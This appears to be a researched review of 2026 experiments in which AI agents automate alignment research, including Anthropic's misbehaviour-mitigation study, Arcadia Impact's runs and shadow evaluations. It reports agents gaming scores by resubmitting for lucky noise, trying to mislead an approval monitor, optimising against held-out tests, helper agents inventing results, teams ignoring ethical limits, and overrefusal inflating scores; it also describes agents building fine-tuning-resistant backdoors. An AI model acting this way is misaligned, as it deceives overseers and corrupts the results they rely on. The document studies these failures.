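Bowkis and colleagues had warned about automating research whose results people are bad at judging. For its next experiment, published in August 2026, Anthropic chose problems that already have tests. Chen and colleagues had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. They considered this work comparatively safe to automate because they could use benchmarks chosen in advance to determine whether a method works.

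In March, a precursor from Anthropic, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had described an agent that fine-tunes a model with little human help to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. The August study was much larger, compared the agents with human researchers, and included a trial on one of Anthropic's own commercial models.

### Five agents for each problem

Each team of five agents worked on one problem, using a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) that had that problem. Four other agents first surveyed the research literature. Each of the five then repeatedly read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, wrote it up, got the code approved, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. A run lasted up to 48 hours. Model fees were about $4 per agent-hour, or at most $960 per team, not including the GPUs.

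This is a fixed workflow, which Wen and colleagues had found to hurt performance while developing the April experiment. Chen and colleagues did not test a looser version, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the workflow hurt their agents' performance. The workflow did let them put a check at every step.

Most of the checks address a weakness of the April study. The agents had to hand over the trained model, whereas in April they sent only predictions. A separate evaluator ran the model on private test questions and returned only the scores. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and what each one measured, but never saw a test question.

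The April search also used one kind of data and left no untouched test set for the original pair of models. In August, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and Chen and colleagues held out another, which had to measure the same misbehaviour in a new setting. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the held-out benchmark tested an agent using tools. The operating system denied the agents access to the held-out benchmark's files.

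PGR measured success on a single task, so a method could have damaged the model's other abilities without anyone noticing. In August the evaluator rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, grade-school maths or following instructions.

Each agent had to write up its method before seeing any results. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or trained the small model on answers from a stronger one, including the agent itself. Without the ban on stronger models' answers, the agents could have trained the small models to imitate Claude, which would have revealed little about how to align a model more capable than any available teacher.

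Two weaknesses remained. The monitor and the agents ran on the same model, so they may have had the same blind spots. And each team typically scored about 150 methods or more, so its best score was still partly luck.

### A score that punishes uneven progress

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

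The baseline is the untrained model's score. The method's overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for two benchmarks is the square root of their product.

Suppose the untrained model scores 0.6 on benchmark A and 0.5 on benchmark B. A method that raises these to 0.8 and 0.75 closes half of each gap. One that raises them to 0.96 and 0.55 closes 90% of the first gap and 10% of the second. An ordinary average would rate the two methods equally, but the geometric mean does not:

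| Gap closed on A | Gap closed on B | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero, so the agents could not succeed by perfecting one test and ignoring the others. A method can also make large gains on some benchmarks and still get a low overall score. The best method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another but scored only 26% overall, so it must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third.

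Unlike PGR, this score doesn't require a ceiling model. Chen and colleagues also avoided tiny gaps by excluding benchmarks where the untrained model already scored above 0.9. The scores are still noisy because the benchmarks averaged only about 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points for a model that gets 70% right.

### Gains on all ten problems

| Problem | Misbehaviour | Gap closed by the best method |
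|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Saying something it believes is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
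| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These scores are probably too high, because they come from the benchmarks on which the agents were trying to improve. The held-out benchmarks, which the agents never saw, are better evidence. On all ten problems, the method that scored highest in the search also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

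Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each problem to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. In four of the ten cases, the larger model also came from a different family, so these four methods did not depend on one model's quirks. However, the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters.

The last test used Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one AI probes another for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, questioned the model being tested for one, three or five turns, and rated its worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The agents' methods improved the rating for almost every problem and conversation length. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which methods to test with Petri, but did not use Petri to choose anything, so this is the cleanest evidence in the main experiment.

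The results also suggest that the benchmark scores can exaggerate the gains. In three-turn audits for deception, the best method improved the rating from 7.5 to 5.7, which is 28% of the distance to a perfect 1, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. For prompt injection, the rating went from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the distance, which fully supports the benchmark score of 79%. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but the gap for deception is too large to ignore.

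On both problems, a mid-ranked method did about as well in the audit as the winner. It was rated 5.4 for deception and 2.5 for prompt injection. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods per problem and do not draw a firm conclusion. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or the small models may have reached their limit after 30 minutes of training.

When the agents could test only methods that an AI judge considered surprising, their best score on the sycophancy benchmark rose from 23% to 34%. In the audit, however, the method that scored 34% did worse than the one that had scored 23%, and only slightly better than no training.

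### What happened with a single benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap, so the model did worse on the first and hardly improved on the second.

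The method closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out test with tool-using agents. A chart shows this result, but the discussion of the experiment covers only the two failures. A method developed on one benchmark can therefore generalize well to some other tests, but nobody could have predicted which ones.

In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents trained and scored a total of 453 methods, with each team working on a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark. But when Chen and colleagues tried each team's best method on three benchmarks the team had not used, the average change was close to zero.

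Models could also score well on the single benchmarks by refusing too much. On one of them, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. A model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, but it is useless. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

### A cost in following instructions

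The checks on general ability could miss large drops, because a method failed them only if the harm was statistically significant. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count.

Several of the best methods caused drops just below that. Scores on following instructions fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method for reward hacking, which had the highest safety score, also lowered the model's grade-school maths score by 10 points. General knowledge scores did not fall for eight of the ten problems.

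Any single drop could be noise, but ten out of ten is unlikely to be chance. If the results were independent and training had no effect, all ten would drop about once in a thousand times. The ten methods used only five different models, so the results are not fully independent, but even five independent drops would happen by chance only once in 32 times.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Claude had found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but these figures do not support that. The abstract of the paper's first version claimed to preserve general capability, and the revised version changed this to "largely preserving". A check that tolerates any harm within its margin of error can miss real harm, and agents searching for the highest score will tend to exploit that tolerance.

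### Familiar ideas, improved many times

The agents mostly improved methods from the literature. On power seeking, 95% of their proposals used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two responses. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

The best method for reducing sycophancy trained the model on answers from a modified version of itself and used no stronger model. The agents first identified a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to sycophancy. They then pushed the activations away from that direction while the model was answering, a technique called activation steering. This made the answers less sycophantic, and the agents trained the original model to match them.

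Chen and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement by restricting what the agents could do. Agents limited to plain fine-tuning, but free to create any data, closed only 4.5% of the gap. They closed 18.7% when they could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% with no restrictions. The training objective mattered much more than the data for this problem, though each figure comes from a single run.

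In the deception problem, a small model that can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia may give a different answer if the user offers $200 for one or if the prompt claims that the capital is Sydney. The best method trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. A model trained only this way might learn to contradict everything, so the agents added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to affirm the true statement and correct the false one.

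### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers from outside the company to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. Anthropic's team then implemented and tested the ideas.

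| Problem | Agents' best method | Best human idea | Time until the agents passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% | Almost none |
| Deception | 82% | 68% | 9.7 hours |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 15% | 2.8 hours |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% | 14.5 hours |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% | 6.7 hours |
| Power seeking | 41% | 23% | 3.5 hours |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% | 7.4 hours |

The human figures cover only safety. The only idea for power seeking also failed the check on general ability, so its official score was zero.

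The agents won on all seven problems, but the researchers could not run any experiments. This was a severe handicap because the score drops to zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. An agent that scored zero could see which benchmark was responsible and fix the problem, while a researcher never found out. Like the April comparison, this one does not show how well people do when they can both invent and test ideas.

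Anthropic's main chart makes the difference look larger than it is. It shows 85% for the agents on deception and 20% for the researchers. The agents' figure is the average of the best results from several runs, each of which tried many methods, while the researchers' figure is the average of all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68%, 14 points less than the agents' best method in the main run, and used the same basic approach of making answers consistent under pressure.

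On deception, five agents took 9.7 hours to beat the best human idea, or about 48 agent-hours. The six human ideas took up to 48 hours of work in total. The agents' first attempts were therefore no better than the best human idea, and their advantage came from trying many more ideas. Excluding GPUs, 48 hours of work cost about $190 in model fees for the agents and $7,200 in pay for the researchers.

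Chen and colleagues interpret this comparison cautiously. They see it mainly as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether starting from human ideas would help the agents. In 30 runs, the agents began with one of the researchers' ideas and could later abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving each agent in a team a different human idea did not help either, since the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

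Human ideas may still be useful to the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out. Both groups had read the same survey of published research, nearly all of it by people. The result shows that the agents did not need an experienced researcher to pick a starting point from a well-studied field, but they might need one for a problem with little published work.

### All the problems at once

Because a method that fixes one problem can make another worse, Chen and colleagues had agents try to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. Twelve agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve spent a week on one with 72 billion. A Petri audit of 548 conversations scored every attempt.

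The score was the geometric mean of the percentage of the gap closed on each behaviour that improved, multiplied by the share of behaviours that improved. A method that closed 40% of the gap on each of five behaviours and did nothing for the other five would score 0.5 × 40% = 20%. An ordinary geometric mean would have been too strict, since one unimproved behaviour out of ten would have reduced the score to zero.

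The best accepted methods scored 21.6% on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger one. The ten behaviours conflicted little with each other, and the main conflict was with helpfulness. One method scored 48% on the smaller model but failed a check for refusing too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods the evaluator rejected on that model, 69 failed this check. Even the winning method was rated slightly worse for unnecessary refusals than the untrained model, though the difference was just within the margin of error.

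### Training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The most ambitious trial used the same approach on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, a restriction meant to keep the trial fast and cheap.

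It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%.

Anthropic hopes that a weaker model will one day align a stronger successor, and presents the trial as an early test of this. However, the two models were very close in capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI.

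The comparison between 65% and 72% also favours Sonnet 5. Its 65% is the best result from more than 50 attempts to improve on the same audit, and Chen and colleagues report no separate test of the winning model. The released model's training was meant to improve its behaviour far more widely. A fairer comparison would test both models on a new audit not used in the search.

The appendix on the joint audits lists ten behaviours that differ from those in the main experiment. They include self-harm, sexual content, child safety and emotional reliance, but not power seeking or reward hacking. If the Opus 4.8 trial used the same list, it mostly measured how the model behaves in conversation rather than as an agent.

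The 2,400 examples of good behaviour may not be an adequate replacement for the usual training. In other research on its models, Anthropic found that training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often insufficient, and that teaching a model why some actions are better than others generalized better. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and commercial models undergo a lot of it.

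In its announcement, Anthropic calls the method "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production alignment procedure, without explaining what it measured. If it counted training examples, the production procedure would have used about 36 million. Neither version of the paper includes the 15,000 figure. Chen and colleagues instead compare their 2,400 examples with two published training procedures for open models, which used about 300,000 and 1.4 million human or automated comparisons, or about 125 and 580 times as many.

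All of these ratios count only the final training data, not the alignment training that the early version had already received, the failed attempts, or the audits that identified the best attempt. If each of 50 attempts went through 548 audit conversations, as on the open models, the search used more than 27,000 conversations. The search was still quick, but it needed far more information than 2,400 examples.

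### How far this answers the Sonnet 4 result

In April, a method that worked on small models produced no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. In the August trial, an agent working directly on a commercial model substantially improved that model's audit score. This is encouraging because it suggests that large commercial models are not inherently resistant to automated research.

But the experiment does not show that methods found on small models carry over to commercial ones, which was the question in April. Chen and colleagues did not report trying any of the methods from the small open models on Claude. Their successful tests on larger open models are closer to the evidence needed, but do not settle the question. If methods do not carry over, agents will have to search for them on each new commercial model, which is much more expensive than searching on a model that trains in 30 minutes.

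The August task was also easier because the agents had a direct measure of the behaviour they were trying to change, whereas EM posterior had to improve on a weak teacher's labels without access to the right answers. The August success therefore provides little evidence about weak-to-strong supervision, or about how to align a model whose behaviour people cannot reliably assess.

### Cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods

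After the runs, Chen and colleagues used Claude models to search the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. One model rated how suspicious each part of a record was, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious records in full. They confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%.

In most of these attempts (26), the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 attempts, the agents built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. In 8, they tried to mislead the monitor that had to approve their plans. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

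This rate is much more informative than the April account, which gave none. It is a minimum, because the search could find only cheating that the monitor recognised. Two of the three kinds of cheating involved some effort to hide the agent's actions, which is more worrying than chasing lucky scores. The monitor caught these attempts largely because the agents wrote down their intentions. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it found most of the cheating, but warns that the same method may not work with future models, whose reasoning could be harder to read.

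### A narrower title

The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised version is called *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The experiments and main results are the same, but the new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to problems that researchers already know how to measure. The revised abstract also makes clear that the human researchers had only one attempt at each idea.

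The revised version also changes the explanation of why this research should be safe to automate. Chen and colleagues first wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, but they now refer to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. The new wording is more accurate because people choose the benchmarks and AI judges score some of them, and both can introduce errors.

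The new title fits the evidence better. Agents can improve a score only where a benchmark exists, and some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. Others may appear only when a model has been working for days. Testing a fix for those would take far longer than 30 minutes, so Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to slow down on these problems while capabilities research keeps getting quick feedback. They suggest training models to predict which failures the next generation will have and which experiments are worth running.

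Tests can miss even the failures that companies are looking for. In September 2026, after investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, which future agents could try to improve. But an agent working to raise scores on the earlier audits would have had no reason to fix the problem, because those audits had missed it.

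## Research agents run by other groups, July to October 2026

Anthropic chose problems with a clear score for both of its experiments. Between July and October 2026, groups outside the company reported on agents doing research that is harder to score, from writing an essay to answering the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents usually did the engineering well, but some focused on raising their scores and others produced poor research.

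### Three tasks at Arcadia Impact

In August, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three of its runs in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of how Arcadia would score their work. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. The agents could read one another's submissions, but they competed for first place on a leaderboard.

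Nobody can read that much material carefully, so the team used "check-ins", copying an agent's conversation partway through a run and asking the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without the competition. A judge model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted, from 0 for an agent pursuing only the score to 100 for one pursuing the intended outcome.

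The simplest task was to teach a model bundles of concepts, such as the colour red, the animal dog and the shape triangle, so that it could supply the rest of a bundle when given part of it. The score was accuracy on held-out data, provided the model stayed coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

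The team found three exceptions through the check-ins. One agent abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. Another decided that the public score was uninformative and optimised directly against the held-out score. A third concluded that the differences between its top scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, because only its best score would count. Arcadia says this did not lower the overall quality of the run. But the team could not have detected the problem from the rising score, because the best of many noisy scores also rises over time.

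In the second task, the agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a trigger. The backdoor had to survive later fine-tuning without harming the model's general abilities. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, which Arcadia had not intended. They then built harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make backdoors survive random fine-tuning.

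Arcadia calls this by far its most successful run. It thinks the agents were free to pursue what the task was meant to achieve because they could no longer raise the score. That is plausible, but Arcadia did not run the same task with a harder score for comparison, and the agents were still trying to raise scores on tests they had written themselves. The goal was also easy to test, because researchers can check whether a backdoor remains after fine-tuning. The run is good evidence that agents can build a measure for a clear goal, but not that they can do so for a vague one.

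Even in this run, the team had trouble checking the work because the agents' language became steadily harder to understand. In one late submission, an agent promised to complete "the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

The most loosely defined task was to write an essay arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were adopting Claude's opinions by talking to it. Language models judged the drafts. Arcadia hoped the agents would gather new evidence, but after about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the judges were inconsistent, in one case giving the same text 5.75 and then 3.0. They therefore kept resubmitting the same draft to try to get a higher score by chance.

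Arcadia tried three times to stop this:

- It asked the agents to try new things. They made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting.
- It changed the scoring weights. The agents worked out that half the score now came from a debate about the essay, ran practice debates with other models, and decided that this was noisy too.
- It gave them a version of the essay that the researcher had been writing independently. The agents submitted it, saw that it did not score well, and returned to their old draft.

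The third attempt suggests that the problem lay as much in the score as in the agents. If the researcher's own draft scored poorly, the judges were probably not measuring what the researcher wanted. Arcadia also points out that the original instructions were to maximise the score, which conflicted with the later requests. Because the instructions fixed the essay's conclusion in advance, the agents may have inferred that misrepresentation was acceptable.

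Arcadia repeated two of the runs and got much the same behaviour. With one agent fewer, the backdoor team again built its own tests. For the essay, Arcadia replaced Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, extended the run from 6 hours to 16, changed the number of agents and did not intervene. The agents again resubmitted the same text. Without anyone suggesting it, both essay teams also chose the same main evidence, the share of changes to Inspect (a program for testing AI models) that Claude had written. Bowkis and colleagues had warned in May that similar agents may share blind spots, and this agreement shows how little independent evidence a second team can add.

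### How much the check-ins show

An agent can lie in a check-in, and Arcadia warns against relying too heavily on the answers. The questions are also leading. Asking an agent what it would do without a competition suggests that the competition is distorting its behaviour, and the agent may answer accordingly.

The submissions are better evidence than the agent's own account, because ten near-identical entries in a row show that it is chasing the score. Check-ins are most useful for finding the submissions worth reading. Check-ins also uncovered good work in the essay rerun, which the researcher had dismissed entirely. After a restart cleared its context, one agent stopped resubmitting and collected data from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. It went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place.

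Arcadia has not measured how much misbehaviour the check-ins miss, and doing so would be difficult. In October it reported that people and models often disagree about what counts as misbehaviour in its transcripts, so there is no reliable set of correct answers to compare the check-ins with.

### Little help for Arcadia's own researchers

Arcadia Impact built its scaffold partly to speed up its own work, but *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) reports that it did not turn out to be valuable for that. Few of Arcadia's researchers used it, mainly because for most tasks it offered little improvement over their usual way of working. Arcadia gives no measurements of speed, so this rests on the users' own judgement.

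This is partly because the scaffold was best at raising a well-defined score, and Arcadia's projects rarely consist of that. Its researchers spend most of their time thinking through threats, designing experiments and deciding what to run next. By the time a project has a clear score, most of the work is done. Leike, by contrast, estimates that taste takes up very little of his team's time. Both could be right, because Arcadia's description includes a good deal of thinking and analysis that Leike may not class as taste, and his team may do more engineering.

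The agents were extremely good at building and running well-specified experiments, but very poor at interpreting the results and choosing the next question.

Attempts to fix the scaffold created new problems. When Arcadia Impact told the agents to improve a score, they often gamed it. When it told them to do good science and described the score as an imperfect guide, they gamed it less but focused excessively on control experiments on uninteresting details. Every added rule also made the scaffold more work to set up.

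*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) helps explain why a tool for raising scores was so little use. Cotton-Barratt classes designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research, although researchers usually do it as part of their experimental work, and says it is often the hardest part. On this view, AI companies could automate most experimental work and still depend on people to decide what to measure.

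Arcadia tested only its own scaffold and knows little about how AI companies automate their research, so its experience may not apply to them. Bowkis, the first author of the May paper, also collaborated on the scaffold, so Arcadia's experience is not fully independent support for the UK AI Security Institute's objection.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Arcadia's agents always had a score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents a research question and asked for a paper. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the question comes from a high-quality paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper, and have already spent months on the question, review the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

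They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect changes in the character of the incoming data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees, a separate computing budget and full web access.

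The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1. They were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and found the initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents also handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they could not fix. People stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

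Kirgis and colleagues blame the rejections on five failures:

1. The agents had poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish. They rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked. In the tables project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.
2. They did not respond creatively to criticism. A reviewing agent rejected all four drafts it saw in one run and all ten in the other, but the agents mostly answered by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.
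3. They did not back out of dead ends. The tables agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left.
4. They used their time and money badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. Both agents finished with about 60% of their model budget unspent.
5. They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the paid reviewing tool that Kirgis and colleagues had told it to use.

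An agent that drops ideas after one weak test can lose many good ones. If an experiment is so small that it detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops an idea after one negative result will discard 70% of the ideas that work. If it had six good ideas, it would discard all six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶).

The reviewing agent found many of the same faults as the human experts. This gives some support to Leike's claim that judging research is easier than producing it, since the agents could identify problems they did not manage to fix. But the reviewing agent listed the most serious objections among many minor ones. And because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. An outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts of both papers, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

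Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, in case their own scaffold had held Opus 4.8 back. Most of the failures recurred. This agent did find a dataset in which the data had changed naturally, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its chosen solution properly.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. One reviewer, David Africa, had predicted in March that strategic judgement would probably be the last part of alignment research to be automated. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have published the reviews, and the agent's paper and logs for the question whose original paper is now public, so others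 can check at least part of their interpretation.

They also had no human comparison under the same limits, since the original authors worked for much longer and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unspent, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than the number. This is a good answer to the complaint that the agents needed more resources, but it doesn't show how well a skilled researcher would have done in six days.

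The results may also understate what the best models could do at the time. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment with stronger models and more questions.

Two broader evaluations found some of the same weaknesses. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) concludes that current agents work more like "engineering optimizers" than fully autonomous researchers, and that models differ more in reliability than in their best results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open scientific problems, including some running on the newer Claude Opus 5. In early trials, agents often stopped before they had a complete submission, so the scaffold restarted them and had them check whether their work was finished. Restarting prevents agents from stopping early but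 does not improve their judgement. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also ran in a loop that restarted it automatically, and its paper was still poor.

### Why some agents gamed their scores

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents reported negative results and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Yet Opus 4.8, the model in their main runs, had repeatedly resubmitted the same essay at Arcadia.

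| Run | Model | Length | Measure | Human intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia, concepts | Claude, version not given | About 16 hours | Accuracy on held-out data | None reported | Rising score, with some score-chasing |
| Arcadia, backdoors | Claude, version not given | About 16 hours | Survival of the backdoor, quickly at its maximum | None reported | Agents built harder tests and found a useful method |
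| Arcadia, essay | Claude Fable 5 | 6 hours | AI judges | Three attempts to redirect the agents | Repeated resubmission |
| Arcadia, essay rerun | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 hours | AI judges | None | Repeated resubmission |
| Shadow evaluations | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 days | AI reviews during the run, human experts at the end | Bug fix, extension, request for a rewrite | Honest but weak papers |
| Shadow evaluation, rerun | GPT-5.6 Sol | Just over 2 days | AI reviews during the run | None reported | Honest but weak paper |

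The difference most likely comes from how the work was scored. In the essay runs, an inconsistent judge scored every resubmission, so each one was another chance at a high score. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviews were only advice and human experts graded the paper once at the end, so agents gained nothing by resubmitting the same work. But the tasks and scaffolds also differed, and Kirgis and colleagues used a narrow definition of reward hacking. Some of their collaborators thought settling too early on a negative result was a similar fault.

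The choice of model can also matter. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two leading agents the same research loop and data on Quran recitation. One agent aimed for a general solution even when this lowered its score, while the other memorised the examples used for scoring. Each did this in every run. The memorising stopped once the agents were told, in a single paragraph, that there was also a held-out test.

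Longer runs made little difference. The essay agents did no better in 16 hours than in 6, and the agents in the shadow evaluations settled on a direction early, with days left. When the personas agent received an extra 24 hours, it spent nine of them testing a new method, which failed.

People had more influence when setting up a run than when trying to correct one. Arcadia's requests during the essay run achieved almost nothing, but describing the task differently from the start reduced the gaming. The paragraph about the held-out test had a similar effect. Neither change made the agents better at choosing what to study.

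### No published rerun of the April experiment

Wen and colleagues released the code and data for their weak-to-strong experiment, but no outside group appears to have published a rerun, so the April results still depend on Anthropic's own account.

If Arcadia's experience is typical, a second team of Claude agents would probably find similar methods and similar ways to game the score. An outside group would therefore learn more by changing part of the experiment, such as the human baseline or the test questions.

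### When agents divide the work

Agents working in teams may also behave worse than the same agents working alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compared teams and single agents on 12 business tasks. In ten of them, the agents advised a client on problems where harmful options, such as targeting borrowers with expensive loans, were profitable. The other two were software tasks with a similar conflict, such as deciding which patients to treat for sepsis when treatment costs eight times as much as sending them home.

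On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the business goal better than single agents but followed Anthropic's published standards for Claude less closely. On a seven-point ethics scale, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher. This was partly because they refused more often, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams found the same pattern.

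The teams did worse mainly because they divided the work. Agents with narrow jobs overlooked the ethical limits on the whole task, and agents that ignored ethics stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns. Adding a review step was not enough to close the gap.

These were not research tasks, and Anthropic's April agents did not divide the work in this way, so none depended on another to pass on a warning. The risk is greater in a research team where one agent plans, others run experiments and another writes the report, because a doubt about the data could be dropped before it reaches the report. In the shadow evaluations, helper agents misreported or invented results five times. The main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five.

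The gap also depends on the model. Shen and colleagues found much smaller differences in ethics on the consulting tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. Newer models may therefore be less prone to this problem, but the study did not test this with teams doing alignment research.

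## Research speed and readable reasoning at the end of 2026

Handing alignment research to AI agents helps only if alignment then keeps pace with AI capabilities, and is safe only if people can still see what the agents are doing. New evidence on both conditions appeared between August and December 2026.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

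METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

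*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Buying more computing power can also speed up a company, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

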